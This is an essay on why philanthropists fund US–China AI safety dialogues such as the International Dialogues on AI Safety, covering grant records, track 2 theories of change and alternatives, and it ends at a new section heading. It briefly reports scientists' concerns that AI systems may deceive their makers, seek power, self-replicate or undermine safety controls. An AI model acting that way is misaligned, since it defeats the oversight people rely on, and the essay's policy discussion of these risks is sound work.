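# Why funders pay for AI safety dialogues and forums, and what else the money could buy

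## What AI safety convenings are and who has paid for them

An AI safety convening is a meeting, or a series of meetings, where invited people discuss the risks of advanced AI. The word also covers choosing the guests, finding a host and drafting a text that everyone can sign. Since 2023, a handful of philanthropic funders have paid for convenings that bring together scientists and policy experts from rival countries, especially the United States and China. The hope is that people without government authority can agree on dangers and precautions before their governments do. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs it and had held five dialogues by autumn 2026.

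Convenings vary widely in size and output. The Athens Roundtable brought 140 leaders and experts to London in December 2025 and opened with a reception at the House of Lords, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include a Safe AI Forum researcher, is a long report that sets out technical research problems and ties them to areas of policy. Scientist dialogues are narrower than either. Researchers from several countries meet regularly in private, and they often end with a joint statement.

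### Terms

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. In September 2026, for instance, the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In track 2 talks, no participant has government authority. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial but include some government officials.

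Policy transfer is the movement of ideas or information from an unofficial dialogue to the people who make government decisions. As an example of policy transfer, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) claim in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings helped lay the groundwork for the official US–China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, claims more broadly in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that track 2 (unofficial) initiatives "informed" later official negotiations. "Informed" could mean that a negotiator changed position, or that an aide put a statement in a briefing folder.

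In grant-making, a theory of change is the stated series of steps by which a grant is supposed to produce its effect. For a scientist dialogue, the theory might be that prominent researchers from both countries meet, agree on a list of things no AI system should do, and take the list to officials who already trust them, after which a government writes part of it into a rule. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

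Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. If the same researchers would have published the same list anyway as an open letter, the meeting's impact is only what the letter would have lacked, perhaps the Chinese signatures or the audience with officials.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same money or people's time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guides the giving of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its *Initiative Committee* lists two $500,000 grants that one committee made in 2024, one to IDAIS and the other to Saturn Data, a company working on prototypes of "governors" built into AI chips. If only $500,000 had been available, fully funding one would have meant giving nothing to the other. A funder in that position also needs to consider marginal return, the benefit of the next dollar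 or the next meeting. The first dialogue between scientists who have never met may do far more than the sixth, and an average over all six would hide the difference.

### The Safe AI Forum and its dialogues

The first dialogue took place on October 31, 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Scientists and policy experts came from the US, Canada, China, the UK and elsewhere in Europe. Four scientists convened the meeting: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked on the event with FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, and later founded the Safe AI Forum.

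The forum began inside FAR.AI under fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. FAR.AI has given two dates for the separation. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* puts the spin-out in the second half of 2024, while *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), posted on May 1, 2025, announces that the transition is complete. Both dates could be right if the legal step came first and the handover of staff and accounts took some months. The grant record is consistent with this, since one of Tallinn's 2024 grants went through FAR.AI and the other went directly to the new entity. The two organizations remain closely tied, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity.

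Dialogues are the Safe AI Forum's main programme, but it also researches AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops. In March 2026 Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua for a seminar with Yao and colleagues. Grants to the forum therefore do not always fund dialogues.

The second dialogue took place in Beijing in March 2024, over two days at a hotel by the Summer Palace. On the first day the participants agreed on a set of red lines, proposing that nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

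In Venice that September the group turned to enforcement. FAR.AI's summary, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), sets out three proposals:

- Emergency preparedness: national AI safety authorities would meet and commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and drawing up contingency plans.
- Safety assurance: before deploying a model above a set level of capability, a developer would have to present a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe), subject to independent audit.
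- Verification research: scientists would develop ways for states to check whether the safety claims of developers, and possibly of other states, are true.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes one possible measure, which is to make market access depend on compliance with global standards. This is much more specific than the Ditchley appeal for coordinated action a year earlier. Policy experts, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, joined later in the programme and heard the proposals directly.

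The Shanghai dialogue, from July 22 to 25, 2025, dealt with deception. Its signatories held that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' safety controls. They called for mandatory testing and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the dialogue, and the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives afterwards. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) records that China's main AI gathering, the World AI Conference, opened in the same city on July 26 with remarks by the premier. The Ditchley dialogue had also come just before a summit. Presumably the organisers like to release a statement when ministers and journalists are already in town.

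There has been one dialogue in 2026. It took place at the Royal Society in London from April 17 to 19, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice in Chinese. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, co-hosted it. The signatories warned that, on current trends, non-state actors with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse was not far behind, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They urged states to treat this as a common threat and coordinate to prevent it. The London dialogue was mostly about criminals and terrorists, whom Washington and Beijing both already fear, while the Shanghai dialogue was mostly about AI systems escaping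 their makers, a risk whose likelihood governments may well disagree about.

The IDAIS website lists 47 signatories, almost all of them for the first three statements. A count of its entries gives 20 signatories at Ditchley, 25 in Beijing and 33 in Venice. Eleven people signed all three statements, including three who were there as organisers (Heide, McGurk and Gleave). Most of the rest are professors, with Tsinghua especially well represented. The list also includes people from AI companies, such as ByteDance's head of research, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a researcher at Anthropic, although the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. A few signatories hold public posts, including Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator, who signed in Venice. So "track 2" describes IDAIS only loosely, and when a dialogue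 spends its last day with officials, that day is closer to track 1.5.

A dialogue produces a short public statement in English and Chinese, along with conversations and acquaintances that outsiders can't see. The statement binds no one. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists the Venice text as "enacted" in its entry *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024), but the signatories signed on their own behalf.

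### The grant record

The Safe AI Forum's known grants come from three funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants. Tallinn gave twice in 2024, once through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's committee and once through its annual competitive round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). The David and Lucile Packard Foundation lists a grant for 2025 and a smaller one for 2026 (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*).

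| Funder | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 2025 or earlier | $1,167,513 in two grants | To support the Safe AI Forum's "work on AI policy" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, competitive round (Jaan Tallinn's money) | 2024 | $580,000 | General support of the Safe AI Forum, paid through FAR.AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Initiative Committee (Jaan Tallinn's money) | 2024 | $500,000 | General support of IDAIS |
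| Packard Foundation | 2025, for 12 months | $300,000 | "for the International Dialogues on AI Safety" |
| Packard Foundation | 2026, for 12 months | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS, to bring scientists together to work on reducing AI risks |

The grants in the table total just under $2.7 million, of which Tallinn supplied $1.08 million. Only $950,000 is listed specifically for the dialogues. The rest is either general support, which an organisation may spend on any of its work, or support for "AI policy", which could equally mean the forum's research or its meetings. The $580,000 is technically a recommendation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that a few of the grants it lists may fall through for practical reasons.

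Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists no grant to the forum. The fund says the list covers most of its recommendations, so the absence suggests there was no grant but doesn't prove it. The list does include related organisations. The fund recommended $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, a third of it conditional on raising matching funds. It also recommended $400,000 for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, $336,000 for The Future Society, which organises the Athens Roundtable, and $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the London dialogue the following spring. All of this was general support, so it is unclear how much of it paid for meetings.

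Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has made grants to the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua and to AI dialogues run by INHR, an organisation based in Geneva. These dialogues belong to an older style of track 2, in which the participants are more often security specialists than famous computer scientists.

Some support doesn't take the form of grants. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, partnered with the Safe AI Forum on the Venice meeting and hosted it in its own building there, the Casa dei Tre Oci. Its president, Dawn Nakagawa, was also one of the signatories. The two Shanghai institutes and the Oxford group presumably also contributed rooms, staff or contacts. The $2.7 million total is therefore a minimum for the resources the forum and its dialogues have used, and dividing it by five would not give a reliable cost per meeting.

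The money behind other forums is harder to trace. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, held an AI Safety and Governance Forum at the 2025 World AI Conference, but does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 or 2025 lists. Public information shows that the OECD and UNESCO are partners of the Athens Roundtable and that Tallinn gave The Future Society general support ($97,000 in 2024, before the larger sum in 2025), but neither fact establishes who paid for the event.

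Two funders of IDAIS, Tallinn and the Packard Foundation, also contribute to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, a pool of more than $10 million for safety research. The fund began in October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pay into it.

### How much the funders explain

Open Philanthropy's grant page has one sentence on the purpose of the grants and another that places them under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy has mostly directed, repeats both sentences almost word for word. Neither explains why the forum deserved the money or what Open Philanthropy expected in return.

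The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes far more, nearly all of it about procedure. In its competitive round, outside evaluators called Recommenders each draw a marginal utility curve for every applicant, showing how much good each further dollar would do. They then debate and adjust their curves. Tallinn sets a similar curve for how far to defer to each Recommender, software calculates the grant amounts from these curves, and he can make final changes. The fund then publishes the amounts by evaluator group. In 2024 the Safe AI Forum got $545,000 from the six Main Track Recommenders and $36,000 from a simulated average of everyone (the published total is rounded down). It got nothing from the two specialised tracks, on fairness and on freedom.

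These figures are some evidence of who was keen, but weaker evidence than they seem. The fund says that its process favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes, so the $545,000 could reflect one enthusiastic Recommender and five indifferent ones. The zeros may mean only that a dialogue on extreme risk did not fit the focus of the specialised tracks. Recommenders may publish their own assessments if they protect the anonymity of colleagues who want it, and three of the six on the Main Track in 2024 kept their names private.

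The Initiative Committee is even more opaque. It consists of discussions among Tallinn, the fund's advisers Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters at a time. It takes no applications and approaches grantees itself, so the idea for the $500,000 IDAIS grant came from the funder's side. The committee works from a general set of priorities, and for each grant it lists the recipient, the amount and a one-line purpose.

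Packard discloses the grant's amount, term and programme area. Its purpose line for 2026, the fuller of the two, is nearly identical to the sentence IDAIS uses to describe itself on its website, so it doesn't explain why Packard chose to fund the dialogues. Between 2025 and 2026 the grant halved and moved from "Special Initiatives" to a programme on democracy, rights and governance. That could mean Packard plans to support the dialogues long term, or that it is gradually withdrawing.

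Founders Pledge, a funder of the Brookings and INHR dialogues, has explained its reasoning most fully. Its theory of change for track 2 grants is that outside experts provide a "diplomatic subsidy" by doing preparatory work that diplomats lack the time or expertise to do. The three funders behind the $2.7 million have together given only a few dozen words on the purpose of their grants. That doesn't mean their reasoning was thin, since foundations often keep their assessments internal, and a funder has an extra reason to say little when a grant's success depends on the goodwill of Chinese officials. But any account of why these funders chose dialogues has to be partly reconstructed from Founders Pledge's arguments, what the grantees say about themselves, and what else the same donors fund.

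## The case for funding dialogues: cheap influence on several governments

The fullest public argument for funding dialogues is Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. It came out in the second half of 2024, probably in the summer. It cites a Reuters article from June 21 that year, and its example of a scientists' statement is from the Beijing dialogue in March, which suggests that the Venice statement of September did not yet exist. A short summary with a nearly identical title, *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, names the author as Christian Ruhl, the charity's lead on global catastrophic risks.

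Ruhl complained that defenders of track 2 diplomacy usually talk about building trust and finding common ground without explaining how this leads a government to act differently. He read the literature, interviewed organisers, participants and policymakers, and described seven mechanisms: exchanging information, solving technical problems, developing expert communities, supporting official talks, hedging against political change, raising the salience of an issue, and opening channels for use in a crisis.

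Founders Pledge presents the seven as ways dialogues *can* work, and Ruhl concedes in his conclusion that he has only partly validated them. The charity had already made or advised on grants to six sets of dialogues, so it is explaining its own funding decisions, with help from people who run or attend such meetings. Its explanation is still much more useful than a one-line grant purpose, because someone who disagrees can point to the step they doubt.

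### Information, and the race it might slow

In a security dilemma, one country takes steps to protect itself, a rival sees those steps as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe, although neither wanted a fight. Founders Pledge's late 2024 article *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* applies the idea to two countries developing AI. Suppose both would prefer to test their systems carefully. Country B mistakenly suspects that country A is about to deploy something powerful and poorly tested, so B cuts its own testing to keep up. A notices B hurrying and wrongly concludes that B was racing all along.

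The article's historical example is the "missile gap" of the 1950s. American experts believed that the Soviet Union had a stockpile of intercontinental missiles and led a rapid effort to build more. When it began, the Soviets had four and the Americans about forty. Such mistakes may be easier to make with AI, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the abilities of the model inside it.

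A dialogue might correct such a mistake if researchers from A spent two days with researchers from B, learned how seriously B's laboratories take testing, and briefed officials at home. Analysts could then compare the briefing with other evidence, such as chip purchases, and revise their estimate of B, so that A's leaders felt able to wait for the test results. Much of the useful information comes from how participants behave. Founders Pledge suggests watching who attends, who defers to whom, and whether the others treat an eminent safety-minded scientist with respect or ignore her. Participants on both sides expect to report back to their governments, and Ruhl sees some value even in reports that pass through intelligence services, if they are reassuring.

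This chain is most likely to break when the analyst has to decide whether to believe the briefing. Reassurance is easy to give, and Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely outside them. Even true statements may not be believed. In Ruhl's own example of a security dilemma, the Nixon administration renounced biological weapons, but Soviet officials apparently thought this was a trick and kept expanding their own programme. Ruhl thinks more contact between experts might have prevented this. Perhaps it would have, but the Soviets had already heard the truth and dismissed it. He recommends asking for evidence, debriefing participants, and comparing what people say at different dialogues. Those checks should work fairly well for claims about hardware but less well for claims about intentions.

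Accurate information that everyone believes can also speed up a race. Suppose A's analysts think B could be anywhere from twelve months behind to six months ahead. If A's leaders plan for the worst case, they act as though they are six months behind. If a dialogue then narrows the range to B being three to nine months behind, they learn that they lead by at least three months and can use that time for testing. But suppose B really is ahead, and the dialogue narrows the range to B being four to six months ahead. Leaders who were planning for the worst case change nothing. Leaders who were planning around the middle of the old range, with B three months behind, learn that they are losing and hurry.

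Founders Pledge gives two replies to the objection that dialogues could accelerate a race. The first is that both governments already know how valuable AI is. That addresses the fear of alerting a government to AI's importance, but not the fear of revealing a lead. The second, better reply is that uncertain governments tend to prepare for the most extreme case, so reducing their uncertainty usually calms them. This depends on how governments actually plan, and it works best when rivals overestimate each other, as the Americans did with Soviet missiles. The objection probably has less force against IDAIS than against a dialogue among defence specialists, because the published IDAIS statements are about dangers and precautions and don't discuss who is ahead. For the same reason, IDAIS is less likely to correct a false belief about who is ahead.

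Besides conveying information, a dialogue can change how much each side trusts the other. Ruhl treats trust partly as what determines how much weight a listener gives to the other side's statements, and he accepts that a dialogue can lower it. Learning that the other side is dishonest or indifferent to safety is useful too. On this view, a meeting can count as a success even if it increases tension, which matters to a funder who hopes that meetings will reduce it.

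Many organisers and funders rely on a simpler idea, intergroup contact theory, which holds that people who spend time with members of another group become less prejudiced against them. Ruhl declines to use it. The research began with racial prejudice in settings such as shared student rooms, and a 2006 meta-analysis found an average correlation of –0.215 between contact and prejudice, which means that differences in contact account for about 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Ruhl doubts some of the underlying measurements and the reliability of much published social psychology. He also makes two objections that don't depend on the quality of the measurements. Countries often quarrel because their interests conflict, whatever their citizens feel about each other, and nobody has shown how changing the attitudes of thirty people changes the attitude of a state.

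He keeps a related claim. Nearly every organiser and participant he interviewed said that meeting in person matters, and several said that the real progress happens at the bar. Their agreement is weak evidence because they are the people who go to the meetings, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese scientist speaking frankly on a video call that someone might be recording.

### Doing the diplomats' work for them

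Ruhl's term "diplomatic subsidy" adapts an idea from research on lobbying. Some political scientists argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research and time that the legislators' offices lack. Such lobbying "operates on the legislator's budget line, not on his or her utility function", meaning that it gives legislators more resources without changing their aims.

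Dialogues could do the same for diplomats. Two governments might want to limit a dangerous kind of AI training but refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Scientists from both countries could look for a way to check compliance without exposing commercial or military secrets, test it, and draft the technical part of an agreement. Officials would then refine the draft and negotiate the rest. Founders Pledge says officials might not do the scientists' part themselves because urgent business crowds out important business, ministries struggle to keep technical experts, and talking to "the enemy" may be politically impossible.

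Dialogues can also help in smaller ways. Brookings and Tsinghua have used theirs to develop a shared understanding of terms such as "autonomy", and they planned to publish a glossary in instalments. This could keep official negotiators from arguing for a month before they realise they mean different things by the same term.

Like lobbying, a diplomatic subsidy helps only those who already want to act. If neither government wants a limit on training, a well-designed method of checking compliance will go unused. Participants in a new dialogue may also spend years explaining their positions before they can solve anything together, which is why Ruhl favours funding that lasts several years. He warns that a dialogue can elevate one group of experts above the rest of their field, and he thinks an ordinary international scientific conference may be more suitable if the only aim is to solve a technical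 problem. Funders of scientist dialogues should take that last point seriously, because the *Singapore Consensus* already sets out shared research priorities at length. A small private meeting can instead offer access to officials, or candour about what each side would accept.

Expert communities take longer to have an effect. People who attend dialogues learn how the other country thinks about AI. Governments have too few people who understand AI, and even fewer who also understand US-China relations, so they consult or hire the participants. Decisions improve because someone in government knows how the other side will probably interpret them. Participants can also tell each other about politics at home, such as when a new minister is open to a proposal.

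This can affect a decision only if a government appoints these people or consults them, and a dialogue organiser has little control over that. Most IDAIS signatories are eminent professors, who seldom take government jobs. A history of friendly meetings with Chinese scientists might also count against an American candidate for a security post. If expert communities were the main purpose, an organiser would probably invite more people in their thirties and fewer Turing Award winners.

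Many organisers see support for official talks as their ultimate goal. A dialogue can do some of the preparation and show that the other side is willing to talk, then either give way to diplomats or continue alongside them. Ruhl describes how officials use participants to float "trial balloons". Officials in one country ask a participant to present an idea as their own, and if the other side likes it, diplomats raise it formally. If the other side dislikes it, the government can drop the idea without having proposed it.

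A trial balloon only works if officials on one side trust a participant to carry it and officials on the other side correctly suspect that the participant may have been sent. A former official known to both delegations can do this, but a computer scientist with no recent contact in government probably can't. Ruhl cites a statistical study of conflict mediation in which official efforts did better with unofficial help, but he calls it weak evidence because organisers may choose the easier disputes.

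The value of this mechanism has changed since he wrote. In 2024 the two governments had only just begun to discuss AI officially, in Geneva. They were talking again by September 2026, so a new dialogue would now add little by showing that such talks are possible. Helping diplomats with the technical detail is still useful, and may be more useful now that there are negotiations.

### Insurance against a change of government or a crisis

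Dialogues can hedge against political change, because elections interrupt diplomacy. Ruhl imagines an American president who makes progress on a technology agreement, then loses office to somebody with no interest in the subject. The unofficial dialogue continues, and some of the officials who lost their jobs join it. When their party returns to power four years later, both countries can resume their work on the agreement.

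This requires the uninterested president to tolerate the dialogue, and Founders Pledge acknowledges that some administrations could make it difficult to hold dialogues with China. It also helps if the dialogue doesn't seem to be made up of the other party's future officials. Ruhl thinks some track 2 dialogues lean slightly liberal and wants more participants from the right, partly because the Senate has been more willing to ratify treaties negotiated by Republican presidents. Founders Pledge later noted that few dialogues represent right-of-centre American views.

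Events since then have only partly fit the hedging argument. After the American presidency changed hands in January 2025, this unofficial channel survived, with IDAIS meeting in Shanghai and London. But the hedging argument implied that official talks on AI would have to wait for the next administration, and the new one agreed to them. The dialogues may have kept some ideas in circulation in the meantime, though both governments might have started talking anyway once AI had become important enough.

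Crisis channels are the most dramatic of the seven mechanisms. Participants exchange phone numbers and sometimes become friends, so in an emergency they can explain what is happening when official channels are silent. In one of Ruhl's examples, intelligence agencies in country A notice that country B has gathered enough computing power to train an extremely capable AI system. Scientists in A contact colleagues in B whom they know from a dialogue, and these colleagues suggest that the project may be unsafe. A then raises the alarm internationally, and the pressure delays B's plans.

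The reply from B is the doubtful step. A scientist there would have to know about a secret national project and then tell a foreigner, during a crisis, that it was dangerous. Few people in any country would do that, and someone in China would take an enormous personal risk by doing so. The channel is much more plausible when the government in B wants the message to get through, as Chinese officials apparently did in 2020, when they used unofficial dialogues to signal their fear of an American attack. So its main use is probably to let a government say something it can't yet say officially. If the US and China start using their proposed system for notifying each other of AI incidents, they will need such messengers less often, except when official communication breaks down.

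### Putting one issue in front of several governments

Ruhl considers salience the strongest of his seven theories, and the one that published discussions of track 2 diplomacy neglect most. But he later says he has not tried to rank the theories, because their importance probably varies with the country and the subject. His preference is therefore an informed hunch, though it is the closest thing Founders Pledge offers to a central argument.

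Dialogues can raise an issue's salience, which is how much attention decision-makers give it. Officials spend their days on this week's problems, while scientists and donors have time to worry about problems several years away. In a dialogue, experts who recognise a danger first agree on how to describe it. They present it to senior figures in each country, who already listen to some of them. The danger is then more likely to get officials' time, and eventually staff, money or a place in a regulation.

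Founders Pledge argues that a dialogue can influence several governments at once, rather than just one as an ordinary advocacy campaign does, for between $100,000 and $300,000 a session. It also argues that a dialogue makes the message more persuasive. A government that hears about a danger only from its own scientists may worry that taking precautions will leave it behind other countries. If it hears about the danger from a foreign rival, it may suspect a trick to slow it down. A statement signed by leading scientists from both countries eases both worries. The message also reaches decision-makers through fewer people, so it is less likely to be distorted. And dialogues can embarrass people into doing research. If one delegation regularly brings long papers on the misuse of AI and the other brings nothing, the second may start preparing papers of its own.

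A dialogue could influence governments that don't attend. Ruhl expects other countries to copy policies that the most powerful states adopt, so he would invite the United States and China and leave most other governments out. Having fewer participants also makes agreement easier.

Ruhl's argument about closed societies explains why dialogues appeal to philanthropists in particular. A donor who wants to influence AI policy in Washington can pay think tanks, academics and campaigners, who all compete to be heard, but this is rarely possible in Beijing. The law limits how philanthropic money can be used, the authorities may suspect an influence operation, and foreign donors generally don't understand how China makes policy. Donors may also be unwilling to fund institutions tied to the party-state, or worry about accidentally subsidising a sensitive technology. A dialogue avoids some of these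 difficulties because the donor pays for a meeting and Chinese participants take the ideas home themselves. Ruhl calls it one of the only ways philanthropists can influence policy in such countries.

Ruhl came to think that a closed political system might be receptive to foreign scientists, though he first suspected it would ignore them. He draws on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose study of Soviet scientists concluded that centralised power sometimes helped them, because once they persuaded the general secretary, their ideas could prevail against the military and the rest of the bureaucracy. China's Communist Party modelled its structure on the Soviet one, and Xi Jinping has concentrated power further, but Ruhl names the differences between the two countries as a major uncertainty. Centralisation can also hurt scientists, because those who fail to persuade China's leadership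 have few other places to go, whereas people who fail to persuade the president in a democracy can still try the legislature, the courts or the press.

Even when leaders pay attention, they may draw the wrong lesson. A minister who hears from the world's best computer scientists that AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity may decide that their country quickly needs more of it. The scientists can try to prevent this by pairing the warning with a specific precaution, as the Beijing participants did with their red lines. Officials may also come to see AI safety as a foreign preoccupation. To avoid this, Founders Pledge suggests using money from neutral countries and taking a tone closer to asking the other side's opinion than to telling it what to do.

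Dialogues are more likely to influence governments with specific warnings than with general ones. Governments have held summits on AI safety since 2023, so most senior officials have already heard that AI carries serious risks. But a forecast with a date, like the one about cyberattacks in the London statement, could still change what a ministry works on next month.

Supporters of dialogues also argue that few other donors are interested. According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, unofficial diplomacy programmes involving the United States receive a total of $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy. Such a small field may contain good opportunities that nobody has funded, but it may also be small because other funders looked at it and were not convinced.

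### Getting from the meeting to the ministry

All seven mechanisms depend on policy transfer, because the ideas and friendships a meeting produces change nothing in government if no official hears about them. Founders Pledge therefore recommends against funding dialogues with no connection to policymaking, and tells funders to ask organisers how they plan to reach officials, such as through private briefings or trips to Washington. It also tells funders to look for "convening power", the ability to attract participants whom officials already listen to.

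Some of what Chinese participants learn reaches their government without help, because they usually attend with official permission and have close ties to the party-state. American participants are freer, so their influence is less predictable. A professor can learn a lot in Beijing and never speak to anyone at the State Department.

To address this problem, Founders Pledge has since made a grant to set up a forum for dialogue organisers, officials and funders. *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks*, by Founders Pledge, describes the forum, which meets twice a year at the National Academies in Washington. Organisers of American dialogues with China, Russia and India meet the main funders and officials from bodies such as the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council. They share what they have learned, within the confidentiality rules of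 each dialogue, and plan future meetings.

The reasons given for the grant candidly criticise the field. Organisers set up their dialogues independently and knew little about each other's work. They invited the same leading Chinese experts to several dialogues on similar topics while neglecting other topics, and they had no systematic way to brief policymakers. Founders Pledge says in the same article that many of the dialogues have been highly effective, but it is hard to be confident of that if policymakers were not briefed systematically.

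### The Safe AI Forum's own account

The organisers of IDAIS put more weight on coordination than Ruhl does. The Safe AI Forum says its mission is to drive global coordination to minimise extreme AI risks and ensure that everyone shares the benefits of AI. It hopes to do this through "shared understanding and collaboration among key global actors". In Ruhl's terms, this combines salience with problem solving, because scientists agree on the danger, publish that agreement, and work out what governments could do together.

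The forum's research has a similar aim. MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes projects on how verification could support credible international commitments and on practical areas for coordination between China and the West. The verification work addresses a gap in the salience argument, because two governments that worry about the same danger may still do nothing if neither can check whether the other is keeping its word.

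Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) made the case earlier in *International AI safety dialogues*, published on October 31, 2023, the day of the first dialogue. They called such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. They wrote mainly for organisers, and drew best practices from past events and the literature on track 2 diplomacy. Fynn Heide went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum, and Ruhl thanks Oliver Guest for comments on the Founders Pledge report. The people who have argued for dialogues in writing are a small group who know and advise one another, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among strangers.

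Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four scientists who convened the first dialogue, makes the boldest claim about the dialogues' results. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he says that many governments, including China's, have used the dialogues' statements as a reference in forming their policies and regulations. If he is right, the salience mechanism has worked all the way through to policy. Zhang is well placed to know what happens in Beijing, but he is vouching for his own project and names no specific policy.

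### Safety without agreement

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a case for exchanges that depends less on agreement between governments. Matt Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He published the paper on July 23, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Beijing and the two governments had agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. The view is his own and Carnegie takes no institutional position, but Carnegie has a stake in the subject because Founders Pledge funds it to host track 2 dialogues on extreme risks from frontier AI.

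Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force between the United States and China are probably impossible for now. Each country will take precautions when it believes its own security requires them, whatever the other does. Nobody yet knows how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so helping both countries get better at building it safely matters more than getting them to promise to do the same things. An AI disaster in one country could spread to the other, so each has a selfish reason to want the other's safety work to be competent.

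One of Sheehan's two aims for the exchanges is to improve safety directly, by sharing information about new threats and about how to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. The United States has more experience of technical safety research. China has spent four years building a system of mandatory registration, testing and technical standards, and Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from it without copying its censorship. He would use the official dialogue for sensitive subjects and track 2 dialogues for the rest.

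There are fewer steps between meeting and effect here. An engineer can learn a better test, go home and run it without a minister's approval. But the engineer's employer still has to use the test and act on the result, perhaps by delaying a profitable product. Some tests are also close to instructions for building the ability they are meant to detect. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share techniques that add far more safety than capability. He imagines one that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, and says that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure "25 per cent safer", so participants would have to debate each technique on its merits.

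Sheehan also wants mutual awareness. If leaders know nothing about the other country's safeguards, they will assume there are none, which brings back the security dilemma. He wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding of the technology, which is harder to fake than good intentions, and doesn't ask either to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, American officials can't simply believe them. But a long technical discussion usually makes it obvious whether people have thought about a problem and worked on it.

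That is a better answer to the problem of belief than Ruhl's, at least for technical knowledge. But dialogues attract the people who care most about safety. Americans who spend two days with China's best safety researchers may overestimate how much an ordinary Chinese developer does about safety, and their Chinese counterparts could make the same mistake about Silicon Valley.

Sheehan also opposes any deal in which China does more safety work in return for looser American controls on chip exports, because he thinks work done half-heartedly as a concession won't succeed. If Chinese officials want only a trade, he would walk away. He admits that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and treats a binding agreement as a possible bonus.

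Founders Pledge now makes a more ambitious claim, describing cooperation between great powers on its current programme page as a *precondition* for getting through the arrival of transformative technology. If that is true, dialogues are valuable because little else will work without the cooperation they are supposed to encourage. If Sheehan is right, dialogues can do some good even when cooperation fails, but they are less central, because he expects each country to make the most important decisions internally, out of national and political self-interest. A donor who accepts his argument for exchanges therefore also has a reason to spend much of the money at home.

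## The case for funding technical research or policy advocacy instead

A donor could instead spend the money at home, paying scientists to make AI systems safer or campaigners and advisers to work for better laws. Supporters of either option can accept most of the case for dialogues and still think their option would do more good with the same money.

### Agreements need tests that work

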